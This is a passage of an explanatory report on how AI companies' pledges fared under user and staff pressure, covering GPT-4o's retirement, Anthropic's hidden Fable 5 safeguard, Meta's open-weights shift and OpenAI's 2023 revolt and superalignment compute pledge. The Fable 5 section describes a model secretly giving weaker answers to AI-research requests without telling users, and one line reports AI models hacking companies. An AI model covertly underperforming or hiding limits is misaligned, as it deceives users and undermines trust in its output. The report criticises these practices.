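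Many expected users to save GPT-4o again. As one Reddit user put it in TechRadar's *‘Time to cancel’: OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again*, "We brought 4o back last time. We'll bring it back again." They did not succeed. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model left ChatGPT on 13 February, though it remained in the API. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users had started to build their own versions. The protest went on for months. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 of the campaign's posts by theme and put 11% under collective action and 15% under people's experiences with the model. The 2026 ChatGPT boycott over military work was a separate protest.

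### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. According to the card, if someone asked Fable 5 for risky help with biology or hacking, the request would go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would be told. But if someone asked for help building the most advanced AI models, such as designing the systems used to train them, Fable 5 would answer the request itself, but less well than it could, and "these safeguards will not be visible to the user."

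Willison (2026) preserved the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the user's request, by adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered, or by using a slightly retrained version. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, nearly all of it from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for restricting the help and for hiding the restriction. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says the company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but the people most willing to break that rule would ignore it unless something enforced it. Anthropic's developer account explained the secrecy in a statement that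 Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The account said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and interfere with fewer innocent requests.

Critics objected within hours. They were defending what Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, called a basic expectation, that a tool either does what it is asked or tells the user it won't. The dispute did not concern an earlier pledge by Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, was appalled that his access to tools for his work could be "rug pulled in an under the table fashion". The restriction was narrow, but anyone doing AI research who got a poor answer could wonder whether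 it was deliberate.

A second complaint was about power. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". In a section title of the revised system card, Anthropic still calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards", which doesn't help its case that safety was the only motive. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, some of them possibly commercial, not to help rivals build frontier models, but that hiding the restriction was a serious mistake.

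Anthropic soon conceded that it should not have hidden the safeguard. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company amended the system card on 11 June. Since then, the Claude apps have openly sent requests that trigger the safeguard to Opus, as they already did with requests about hacking. Programs that use the API get a refusal with a reason.

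Researchers still could not get Fable 5's help in building a frontier model, and Willison thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals. The change may have caused more refusals at first. Anthropic had said that hidden safeguards could be narrower, and it warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible ones.

### Exit, voice and embarrassment

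Of the three developers, only Stability faced a documented exit before it gave way. Civitai had stopped hosting the model and kept the ban for more than two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic changed course so quickly that few people could have moved to another product, though both companies may have acted to prevent departures. Complaints, or "voice", often work this way because they warn a company that customers may leave.

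A developer's concession can help show whether it was responding to embarrassment or to the loss of users. If Anthropic had mainly feared losing the people whose work it had restricted, it would have relaxed the restriction. Instead it removed the secrecy, which had offended a much wider public, including AI safety experts who usually side with the company. It had also filed confidentially to go public just over a week before, so this was a bad time to look untrustworthy. Embarrassment therefore explains Anthropic's concession better than the loss of the affected researchers, although the company may also have worried that other customers would stop trusting its answers.

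Microsoft posed a more direct threat to Fable 5's sales, over data storage. Anthropic stores what Fable 5's users write for up to 30 days so that its safety classifiers can work, and for up to two years if they flag a violation. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model for this reason. Anthropic had not changed the storage rule when it apologised for the hidden safeguard. Changing it would have been harder because the classifiers depended on the stored data, whereas making a refusal visible required only some engineering and accepting more false positives. How hard a concession is for the developer may therefore matter more than whether critics leave or merely complain.

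Nobody can tell from sales whether the hidden safeguard would have driven customers away, because Anthropic suspended access to the model one day after it amended the card. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the suspension lasted from 12 June to 1 July and was due to a US government export-control order.

OpenAI's first concession is harder to classify. Users were angry, some were cancelling, and Altman admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on had been a mistake. Restoring GPT-4o was also easy, because OpenAI was still running it for developers. The second protest was better organised, with a deadline and a promise to cancel together, but it failed. By then OpenAI had newer models that it thought would satisfy most people, and fewer users disagreed. Good organisation raises p, the chance that people will leave, but it cannot make up for a small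 L, the harm they would do by leaving.

### Why the concessions did not bind later decisions

Users had the most leverage when a new model was released. In June 2024 Stability needed hobbyists to adopt its new model. In August 2025 OpenAI was trying to present GPT-5 as a triumph while customers complained about it. By the time each company tightened its terms again, the launch was over and the users' favourite model mattered less to its business. The concessions also gave the developers time. In the six months that GPT-4o was back, OpenAI released two successors and most of GPT-4o's users stopped using it.

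Users could have asked for terms that were harder to escape. Civitai might have insisted that each download remain subject to the use policy in force on the day it was made. ChatGPT subscribers might have demanded 90 days' notice instead of "plenty". A fixed number would have made a breach obvious and helped them agree on when to leave, though it would not have given them the power to enforce it. But OpenAI conceded within a day, before its critics had organised or settled on what to ask for, and many of them then had less reason to leave. The campaign later accused Altman of using the October assurances to keep subscribers over the holidays. It offered no proof that he intended this, but the assurances may well have had that effect.

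Synadia's retreat over NATS lasted partly because a foundation ended up with the project's name, website and repositories. Stability's and OpenAI's users got only statements, which the companies could reinterpret. People who had SDXL on their own computers were better protected because they could keep it even if the policy later changed.

Anthropic's concession differs in that the company is not known to have gone back on it. But the company promised very little about the future. When its developer account wrote, "You will see this every time it happens," it was describing one safeguard in one model. The company also said that users should have visibility into its safeguards and the reasons for them, which is a broader principle but not a rule about future releases. Earlier complaints had not prevented the episode either, though developers had accused Anthropic only months before of quietly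 making changes that worsened its programming tool, Claude Code.

Such a promise would be hard to police. Everyone notices a new licence or a missing model, but users cannot easily tell whether a developer deliberately made an answer slightly worse. The public found out about Fable 5's hidden safeguard because Anthropic had described it in the system card. After seeing the reaction, another developer might decide against hidden safeguards, or might use them and leave them out of its system card.

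## Meta's promise of open models

People who had SDXL on their own computers could ignore the rules that Stability wrote for its later models. Similarly, developers who had built on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight language models, could keep using it after April 2026, when Meta released a more capable successor that nobody could download. But they could not make the next version themselves. Meta also earned so little from them directly that it had few sales to lose if they left.

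### What Zuckerberg promised

Meta published the first Llama in February 2023. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, released Llama 3.1 with an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta was "committed to open source AI" and presented Llama as something developers could rely on for the long term. He expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025.

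He also explained why openness suited Meta. The company did not make its money by selling access to AI models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. Meta had long had to follow Apple's rules on iPhones, and he did not want it to depend on another company's closed system. He added that earlier open source projects, including React, had helped Meta. Such reasons can make a promise more believable than strong wording does, because people expect a company to follow its interests. But they also make the promise depend on interests that may change.

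The essay left Meta free to decide which future models to open and under what licence. Three months earlier, Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would hold a model back if new abilities made publishing it irresponsible. Llama was also less open than the essay suggested. Its licence forbade some uses and required companies with over 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, so it did not meet the Open Source Definition.

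A year later, Zuckerberg added a broader reservation in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025. He wrote that the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should be shared "as broadly as possible", but that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to open less. The letter weakened the pledge because Meta alone would decide how much care was needed.

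### From Llama to Muse

Critics alleged that the training data for Llama 4, released in April 2025, had included answers to the tests used to rank it. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. Wang's new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, started again with a family of models called Muse.

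Meta released the first of them, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, but kept the weights private and did not disclose how many parameters the model had. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open source models in future, but gives no date for them.

Meta released the first, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to open a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". This was a generous offer at the time, because Spark 1.2 was the most advanced model Meta had on the market (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026).

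Meta kept this promise on 15 October, just over nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced that anyone could download the model's 816 billion weights. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) gives the version number, which Meta's announcement omitted.

Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company would not say whether it would open that model. On 12 October, three days before it published Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Constantin (2026) quotes Wang's new policy in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*: "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models".

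| Release | Model | Weights published? | Meta's best released model at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Yes | Yes |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Yes | Yes |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | No | Yes |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Yes | No |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | No | Yes |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | No | Yes |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Yes | No |

Muse Spark Open also has a stricter licence than Glimmer. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse", companies above a revenue threshold need a separate agreement with Meta, and everyone must follow an acceptable use policy. The terms also cover the model's outputs and anything derived from the model, much as Stability's licence did. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue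 only the worst violations.

Whether Meta broke its 2024 promise depends on what the promise meant. If Zuckerberg promised only that Meta would keep publishing some models, the lapse was a pause of about 16 months, after which Meta resumed. But he told developers to expect the best models in the industry to be Llama models. Meta was then publishing the weights of its best models, and developers had good reason to think it would continue. It stopped in April 2026, and Wang's statement made the change a policy.

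### Why a model is harder to fork than a program

The people who forked Redis and Terraform started with the same files the original programmers had been editing, so they could read the code, change a line and see what happened. A model's weights are billions of numbers that a computer calculated from a huge collection of text and images, and someone who downloads them doesn't learn how to produce a better set.

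For this reason Lambert (2026), in the lecture *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models published with their training data and code, and classes Llama and Muse as open weights. Few models meet the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Glimmer's users can alter the model but do not get everything used to make it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* (2026).

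People who have only the weights can still run a model on their own machines, fine-tune it for medical or legal work, and share the result if the licence allows. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, for example, is a copy of Muse Spark Open converted to work with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home.

Making a successor is much harder. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new style or task, but most of its general ability comes from the original training. To train a new generation, a group would have to collect and clean its own data, then work out the training recipe, including how to mix the data and how to handle training failures. It would also need a lot of computing power. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, before paying for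 staff, data or failed experiments.

Three companies were able to start OpenTofu by promising to pay 13 engineers, but no group of Llama's users could have replaced Meta so cheaply. In *Muse Wonder*, an interview on Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg recalled preparing to write a cheque for "$100 billion, $200 billion" at the end of 2025, before anyone had seen the new models. That money pays for data centres that will serve many models and products, so it overstates the cost of training one model.

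Volunteers' contributions are also harder to combine for models than for software. If one person fixes a bug in OpenTofu and another adds a feature, the next version can include both. People have found ways to merge fine-tuned models, but none that dependably turns a hundred specialised versions of Llama into one that is better at everything. A community can therefore produce thousands of useful variants of Llama without producing a successor to it.

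A wealthy company could partly get around these limits by continuing to train from published weights, or by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark. But Llama's outputs are a poor way to teach a model abilities that Llama lacks. A fork would have a better start with a model whose makers publish everything, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2 or the national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers, though it would still have to pay for the computing.

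A developer who breaks with Meta therefore keeps the Llama models already released but cannot continue the project. Valkey, a fork of Redis, started out equal to it and kept improving, while an old Llama model only falls further behind. A threat to fork Llama would have been hard to believe, so developers who wanted to pressure Meta had to threaten to switch to someone else's model.

### Where Llama's users could go

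That was easy by 2026, because several companies were giving away better models. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish open models, including Alibaba's Qwen family and Moonshot's Kimi. Two American models, Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection's Beam, were released in October 2026. Lambert estimated that without them, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. The French company Mistral had announced a strong new model that month but had not yet published its weights.

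In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch between models, so it probably attracts people who care more than most about price and choice. Developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into finished products than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on poor tools.

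Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones in ability by about four months on average. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of tasks a model can complete, is 4.4 months. A developer who refused to use closed models would therefore have given up only a few months of progress, if they were willing to use Chinese open models.

Many seem reluctant to use Chinese models. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open models get far more use than Chinese models of the same size and ability, even when the Chinese ones come out first. Meta's change of course left organisations that rule out Chinese models with a much weaker set of alternatives. The choice has since improved. By early December, when Lambert discussed it in *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), Amazon also had an open model, Ergo.

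### Why the risk of losing developers did not deter Meta

Most of Llama's users could leave, but their departure would have done Meta little immediate harm. A developer who replaced Llama with Qwen had not been paying Meta for a subscription. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that giving Llama away did not cost Meta sales, and by the same reasoning, losing its free users did not either.

Llama brought Meta indirect benefits. Nolan writes that it gave the company influence over the wider AI ecosystem, even as rivals earned more by selling access to their models. Outsiders also built tools for Llama that Meta could use. But these benefits depended on people wanting the model, and Llama 4's reception was middling. ot.gr (2026) attributes Meta's change of strategy to that reception. Developers who had already moved to a better model could no longer threaten to leave.

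Meanwhile Meta had more to gain from keeping its models closed. It offered Muse Spark to selected partners through a private API and opened a paid API to other developers in July 2026, so selling access was becoming part of its business after all. It had also spent heavily on the new models, and publishing their weights would have let competitors sell the same service without paying for the research. Riehle had seen the loss from departures (L) fall and the gain from a reversal (G) rise as software companies matured, and at Meta both changes took about two years.

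Zuckerberg's "careful" letter gave developers some warning more than eight months before the closed release, far longer than users of Redis or Terraform had. Yet nobody seems to have organised an ultimatum like OpenTofu's. One reason may be that people who were leaving for a better model could not credibly offer to stay if Meta kept its promise.

Many people complained after the closed release. In *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1*, Osmani describes developers who saw it as a loss, including one who called it a major fumble that Meta could still fix. Osmani thought the decision was defensible but argued that releasing even a slightly weaker open model alongside the closed one would do a lot for Meta's reputation with developers. Three months later, Meta did almost exactly that.

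### Why Meta returned to open weights

Zuckerberg's explanation was that AI should not belong to a few. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss. According to Constantin, he told another interviewer in September that it was quite dangerous for rivals to train more advanced models without releasing them. About five weeks later, Meta launched Muse Wonder and kept its weights private. Fear of centralisation can explain why Meta opens some models, but it would be a stronger reason to open the best ones.

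Wang gave safety as one reason for keeping those models closed. The concern has some basis, since Fortune (2026) reports that AI models, including Meta's own, hacked other companies on at least three occasions. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it. But Wang's second reason was the models' capabilities, which are what customers pay for. His statement doesn't show how much Meta was trying to protect the public and how much it was trying to protect its sales.

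If Meta returned to open models to win developers back, this would be a case of restoration. Meta certainly wanted developers to use Muse Spark Open, since it arranged for several hosting companies to offer the model from the first day and published tools for adapting it. But the timing suggests a weaker link to the protests, because Zuckerberg promised new open models on the day Muse Spark came out, before developers had reacted to it. He may have been thinking of the people who had abandoned Llama earlier. However, Meta has not published how many there were, and a company trying mainly to attract developers would probably have given its larger model a simpler licence. Lambert calls complicated licences an unnecessary risk for AI companies that want to regain users.

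Competition from China is a better-supported explanation. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) describes the pressure that improving models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba put on American companies. Wang told reporters that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American. The Chinese models also reduced the revenue Meta would give up by releasing its own. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download, so Meta could not have charged much for it. Chinese developers had reduced G much as Amazon's forks did for Elastic and Redis, by making what the company withheld easy to get elsewhere.

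Politics in Washington may have affected the timing. According to The American Conservative (2026), officials accused Moonshot in July 2026 of secretly training on American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions. On 28 July Zuckerberg argued in the Financial Times against banning Chinese models, which suggests that he was not only trying to remove competitors. Less than two weeks later, he published a 6,500-word essay with the Glimmer release. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg asked the authorities to reconsider their hostility to distillation. He also wanted fewer restrictions on training data. A company that publishes American open models can present these requests as serving the national interest, and Nolan thought Meta was hoping for this advantage. But politics cannot explain the original plan, which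 Axios had reported in April.

The EU's AI Act offers a smaller incentive. Constantin notes that it exempts genuinely free and open models from some paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". The exemption could help Glimmer, but it is less likely to help Muse Spark Open, which is far larger and has a restrictive licence.

Meta's weak position against its American rivals is also only part of the answer. Chan writes that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Nolan suggests that it wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors. But Meta was also behind in April, when Muse Spark ranked fourth on a widely used index of model ability, and it released Muse Spark as a closed model.

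Meta's decisions in 2026 fit a simpler rule, which was to keep its best model closed and open models that were smaller or that it had already replaced. Spark 1.2 was Meta's best model when it promised to publish the weights, but Meta had a better one by the time it did. The delay may have been for safety training, and Meta may not have planned to have a better model first. Still, the rule suggests that Meta opened models when it had little left to gain by withholding them. Chinese competition helped reduce that gain, and the political benefits made opening models more attractive. Departing developers probably contributed mainly by making Chinese models popular rather than by threatening Meta.

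The new promises leave Meta about as free as the old one did. Wang said Meta intends to keep releasing good open models, without saying how good or how often. Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check that models meet them. This might prevent Meta from publishing a dangerous model, but Meta could still withhold any model that meets the criteria.

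## OpenAI's staff: a mass threat to resign and the departures that followed

People who downloaded Llama got a finished model but not the ability to build its successor. A developer's own researchers have that ability, so their threats to leave should be much harder to ignore. In November 2023 almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to resign, and within two days their chief executive was back and most of the board had gone. The next year, several of the company's leading safety researchers resigned after OpenAI had reportedly failed to keep a promise to their team, but resigning did not get them what they had been promised.

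### The board and the dismissal

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which could take investors' money but limited how much they could earn. The nonprofit's board remained in charge. Helen Toner, a former director, explains in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* that the board existed to put the company's public mission ahead of profits and investors' interests. This structure was a pledge that the nonprofit would have the final say over the company.

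Microsoft was by far OpenAI's largest investor, with $13 billion committed by 2023, but had no seat on the board. On Friday 17 November 2023, Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, voted 4–0 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, without consulting Microsoft. They said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned within hours. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and found that Microsoft's leaders heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

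Toner says the directors told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Redis and HashiCorp had also acted without warning, and their new licences survived the first protests. But the directors only had to vote again to undo the dismissal, which is easier than reversing a licence change after competitors have already forked the software.

Microsoft spent Saturday setting up a subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him, and had the papers ready to file on Monday morning. On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

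On Monday a letter began to circulate among OpenAI's employees. The signatories said they would join Microsoft "imminently unless all current board members resign". Fortune (2023), which printed the letter, counted more than 500 names. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to stay.

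### Why the threat was credible

OpenAI's employees had jobs to go to, which made their threat to resign more credible than signatures alone, since people often sign letters without meaning to act. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their pay. Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, cites messages in which OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. The lower figure averages about $32 million per employee, although the holdings were very unequal. With that offer, employees had almost nothing to lose by switching employers.

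Employees who stayed at OpenAI after the dismissal stood to lose money. Before it, OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their equity at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, thought the sale now almost certainly would not go ahead. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that key employees' units, which entitled them to a share of future profits, would have been worth $10 million or more. Employees who wanted that money had good reason to sign, since they might get it from either a restored OpenAI or Microsoft.

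Microsoft could also carry on the work. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied OpenAI's computers. According to Windows Central, Nadella said of Microsoft's position, "We have the data, IP rights, and all the capability," a remark that came up again at a trial in 2026. Microsoft would have had the technology, the machines and the people who had built the models, whereas OpenTofu had to begin with programmers who were new to Terraform.

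OpenAI's staff had little of the usual difficulty in coordinating a departure. Once 97% of them had signed the threat to resign, nobody who left would have gone alone, and the few who stayed could not have run the company. Nobody knows how many would have left, but even if only half had, the board would have lost much of the organization it was supposed to govern.

Toner gave the best evidence that the job offer mattered. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports her testimony that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and "changed the calculus for us" about how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. She did not explain the change in that answer, but a plausible reading starts from the signatories' claim that the board had said letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with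 its mission. Directors who believed this might have accepted the loss if the staff had scattered. Microsoft's offer meant that the same people would probably continue the same work under Altman, at a company with no nonprofit board above it.

*Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said he feared the staff would go to Microsoft's competitors and that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". But the offer to hire them also gave him influence over what came next. When Altman and others asked his opinion of possible directors, he objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to rivals. According to GeekWire, he told the court that OpenAI could have ignored him.

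### Two accounts of the revolt

The employees presented themselves as defenders of OpenAI's mission. They accused the directors of undermining it, failing to support their allegations against Altman with evidence, and lacking the competence to oversee the company. One signatory, the research scientist Noam Brown, wrote that unless Altman and Brockman returned, "there will be no OpenAI left to govern", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

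Toner described the staff as having much less freedom to choose. She said employees heard early on that either Altman would return at once with a board of his choosing or the company would collapse. She thought this was false, but she understood why it worked. Some employees were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, and others loved their team or did not want to lose their jobs. She also said many were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics.

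The two sides also disagree about why the board acted. Toner cited "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and Sutskever had written a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman rejected such descriptions when he testified (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Taylor, who became the board's chair, said a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Toner and McCauley replied that neither employees nor the public had seen the report.

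The near-unanimous letter doesn't show that the directors were wrong about Altman, because employees with money at stake or a fear of reprisals had reason to sign regardless of what they thought of him. The former directors also have an interest in defending a decision that led most of them to lose their seats. Their secrecy hurt them, because they asked 770 people to accept the loss of their chief executive, and perhaps of a fortune, with only one vague sentence of explanation. A detailed explanation might have kept some of the staff on their side, though probably not enough to outweigh Microsoft's offer.

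The threat met two of the three conditions for protecting a pledge. It was credible, and the board stood to lose almost the whole company. It missed the third because it came after the dismissal, but the board could still give the employees what they wanted, which was Altman and a functioning company rather than a pledge. They used their power against the directors whose independence OpenAI had presented as a safeguard. The nonprofit kept its legal right to dismiss a chief executive, but any later board would know what might happen if it tried. The same employees could have protected a safety policy just as effectively if nearly all of them had cared about it as much.

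### The promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years, a promise that mattered a great deal to a small part of its staff. Compute means computing power, mainly time on the specialised chips that researchers need to train and test models.

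The promise was hard to check because nobody had said how to calculate the 20%. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. One of them said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the final year. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's resources as OpenAI acquired more. OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on the problem, not exclusively for the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many others to contribute.

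All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team received nothing close to 20%, however the promise was interpreted. Its chips came from ordinary budgets that the company reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for more between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. It still published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had prevented its more ambitious work. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

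Most of these sources thought the revolt of November 2023 had made matters worse. The staff's victory weakened Sutskever, the person best placed to hold the company to its promise. He never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. One source, however, said the shortages dated from the team's beginning.

In mid-May 2024 OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research, a change it had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

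Altman and Brockman defended the new approach. They favoured rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building over theoretical work on much more powerful future ones. That may have been a reasonable research strategy, and a company can learn within a year that its first plan was wrong. But OpenAI had promised to provide the compute for four years so that the work would not have to compete with each new priority.

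### Why the resignations restored nothing

The safety researchers left separately and set no deadline. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very powerful AI responsibly, resigned in April. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by late August, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Each departure was a small loss for OpenAI, and nobody who left had offered to stay if the company delivered the compute.

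At the end of his message, Leike urged the remaining employees to change the company's culture and wrote, "I am counting on you" (Goldman, 2024). He didn't ask them to follow him. In Hirschman's terms, he chose exit and asked his colleagues to use voice, though they had just lost two of the strongest advocates for safety.

The departures even made it easier for OpenAI to abandon the pledge. Once the team had gone, there was nobody to ask for the chips and nobody with a clear claim to the 20%, so OpenAI could use them for products or for other research. Losing the researchers hurt the company, but it also meant the company no longer had to provide the compute it had promised them.

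OpenAI's other employees could have threatened the company with a much larger loss, as they had in their November letter six months earlier. No similar letter appeared this time, and they had less reason to write one. The company was growing, their equity depended on its success, and the compute that the safety team wanted would have come out of the supply available to everyone else.

OpenAI responded to the criticism. On 28 May, Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that the company had formed a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman. OpenAI could now point to the committee when people asked who was responsible for safety, but it did not restore the superalignment team.

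### The price of speaking after leaving

Outsiders could not see how OpenAI divided its chips, so they depended on employees to tell them whether it had kept the pledge. The company had made it very risky for employees to do so. In the first report on OpenAI's exit agreement, quoted by Willison, Kelsey Piper of Vox wrote that it forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

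Under these terms, departing researchers could keep their equity if they signed and said nothing, but would lose all of it if they insisted on remaining free to speak. This discouraged them from leaving in public, the kind of departure most likely to affect a developer, because customers and colleagues learn what went wrong. If a safety researcher resigns in silence, people may suppose that the researcher wanted a rest or a better salary.

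Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* summarises a second Vox report, based on leaked documents, in which OpenAI also threatened to keep a departing employee from selling equity. The company was still private, so employees could not sell their equity on a stock exchange.

The threat affected what the public learned about the compute pledge. Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously, because some feared losing their jobs and others their equity.

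OpenAI backed down within about a week of the first report. Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published documents that cast doubt on his account. Business Insider describes April 2023 incorporation papers, signed by Altman, that gave the company handling OpenAI's equity very broad powers, though his signature does not prove that he had read those passages.

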